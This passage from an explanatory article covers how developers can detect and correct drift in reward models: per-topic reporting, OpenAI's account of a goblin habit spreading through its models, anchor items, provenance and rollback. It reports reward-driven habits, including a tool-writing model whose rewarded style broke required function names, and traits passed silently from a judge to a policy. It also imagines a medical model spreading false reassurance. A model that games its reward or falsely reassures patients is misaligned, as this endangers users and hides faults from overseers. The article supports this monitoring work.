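Results can also change if the mix of questions changes, even when the models and labellers stay the same. Suppose a policy answers 98% of routine dosing questions acceptably, but only 90% of questions about kidney failure. If kidney questions grow from 10% to 30% of the total, the overall rate falls from 97.2% to 95.6%, although the policy is no worse at either kind. The policy's answers also change from round to round, which alters what the reward model has to judge.

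Developers can correct for this by reporting each topic separately and calculating the overall figure with a fixed weight for each topic. Separate figures also reveal declines that an average hides. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild decline in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the decline, while one that tracked each topic detected it with the same number of expensive checks. Tracking each topic works only for topics that someone has defined.

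### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

The best-documented case of a habit passing between models is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. OpenAI found this only because it was already investigating complaints about an overfamiliar tone, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few of these words asked for them to be included in the investigation.

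The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Responses with that personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

OpenAI then compared training outputs with the creature words to outputs for the same tasks without them. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

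Developers had applied this reward only when the model was told to be nerdy. Yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs without that instruction as in outputs with it. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which training rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs contained goblins, and the model wrote more of them. Its outputs were then used for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

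OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, telling the model to avoid mentioning them.

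The comparison held the task constant, so it is strong evidence that the reward favoured creature words. The evidence for how the habit spread is weaker, because OpenAI does not report training a model without the reused outputs. It is therefore unclear how much those outputs contributed and how much reinforcement learning had already spread the habit on its own.

### A harmful habit

Suppose a hospital offers a gentle style for anxious patients, and the reward for that style slightly favours the phrase "there's usually no need to worry". The phrase is harmless in most answers, but if it spread to the ordinary style, it could reach a patient who has taken methotrexate every day for a week and needs urgent help.

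Ordinary metrics might look better as this happened. Overdose questions are rare, so false reassurance in every answer to them would barely change the overall rate of unsafe answers. The reward model's average score would probably rise, and patients might rate the answers higher. Once both answers in most pairs contained the phrase, comparisons would provide little evidence against it. OpenAI's staff noticed goblins because they are out of place in technical answers, whereas reassurance sounds like good bedside manner. A habit of leaving something out would be even harder to find, because there would be no word to search for.

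*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a small case in which a rewarded style became harmful. A model that wrote software tools learned to split its code into helper functions because such code tended to pass more tests early in training. By step 6, it was writing elaborate helpers but no longer giving any function the name the task required, so the tools failed. The paper warns that this would be hard to detect from the reward curve alone, and a separate count of mismatched names revealed it. The equivalent for dosing advice would be to track specific failures, such as missed emergency referrals, alongside the average score.

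### Anchor items

Anchor items are fixed outputs with human labels that developers keep out of training and bring back in every round. Because the items stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the reward model. Li used anchor items to distinguish a change in a product from a change in the language model that graded it. When Li replaced the grader with a newer version, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A stricter grading prompt was harder to diagnose because it also triggered the alarm for a product change, but the method still identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

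Frequent checks for drift cause false alarms. Li found that a standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every new observation, raised an alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Checking once a round causes fewer false alarms, but they still add up over many rounds. To limit them, developers can use a stricter threshold for each check or a test designed for continuous use, such as Li's.

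The number of anchors needed depends on the smallest change that matters. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli could detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 essays.

Testing whether people's standards have drifted takes more time. A pharmacist needs more than eight hours per round to relabel 100 anchors at five minutes each, and the anchors must be mixed with new items so that the pharmacist doesn't recognise them. The direction of the changes matters more than their number. If 15 labels change, with 8 moving in one direction and 7 in the other, the pharmacist is probably just being inconsistent. A split of 12 to 3 suggests that the pharmacist's standards have shifted.

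A small set of repeated items can fail to reveal drift in a labeller's standard. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes two people who labelled passages from research papers as annoying or not, with 80 hidden repeats each. One of them labelled 5.6% of recent passages annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch, labelled on a different day. But only two of that person's repeats changed to "annoying", too few to distinguish drift from chance.

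Having two pharmacists label the same part of each batch shows whether one is drifting away from the other. But *Reliability of AI Agents* points out that if both drift together, the result looks the same as a change in the system. Relabelling old outputs can expose this shared drift, because the outputs have not changed.

The main weakness of anchors is that they age. Items from round 1 contain none of the tricks that the policy learned later, so a reward model can look stable on them while misjudging current answers. Their labels can also become outdated when a guideline changes, and a reward model that correctly follows the new guideline will then appear to have drifted. Developers should add some anchors from each round and review the old labels after every guideline change.

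### Comparing successive reward models

Developers can score thousands of stored outputs with both the old and new reward models, which requires only computation. Comparing the scores shows where the models disagree but not which one is right, and it can't reveal an error that both share.

Experts have to judge the disagreements, but there may be too many to review. If the ranking reverses in 17% of 10,000 pairs, a pharmacist would need about 142 hours to review all 1,700. Reviewing 50 reversed pairs about high-risk drugs and 50 random ones would take about eight hours. Developers should include the latest policy's outputs in the comparison, since its new behaviors may not appear in the stored outputs.

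### Provenance

Provenance is a record of where each training example came from. For a comparison, it would include the policy that generated each output, any style instruction, the labeller, the date and the version of the guideline. For outputs reused in fine-tuning, it would also include the reward model that scored them. The records take little storage, but developers have to start keeping them early because they may be unable to reconstruct the details later.

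Such a record lets developers withdraw everything that a faulty reward influenced. Searching for words is less precise. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" in its data were legitimate, so deleting them all would have removed good examples. A search also misses any creature that nobody thought to look for.

Provenance helps only if somebody suspects the right source, and some traits leave no visible trace in the text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small policies to write lists of invented words or numbers, which were scored by a judge that had been given a preference for a particular animal, such as elephants. The rules kept the animals' names out of the lists, but the policies' preferences still shifted towards the judge's animal in 17 of the 46 settings tested.

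The shifts were small. In the researchers' example, the relative likelihood of two animals' names changed by about 7%. But they report that undesirable dispositions could also reach a policy's answers through a judge's scores. Reading or filtering the training text would not reveal the cause. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge and policy came from different model families, which is some reason to choose a judge unrelated to the policy.

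### Rollback

Developers need to save each round's policy, reward model, cut-offs, labelling guideline and list of training data together so that they can roll back to an earlier version. Restoring the round 3 reward model with a cut-off set for round 4 would recreate the mismatch between scores and cut-offs. Storing these versions is a minor drawback compared with losing the improvements made since the restored round, although developers can keep any sound comparisons collected in that time.

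A rollback fails if the earlier version already has the fault. Going back from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 would not have eliminated the goblin habit, which had been spreading since at least GPT-5.1. To find a clean version, developers can give each saved policy the same prompts and count how often the habit appears. They also have to remove the faulty policy's outputs from the shared training data and check any model already being trained on them. Otherwise, the next round may bring the habit back.
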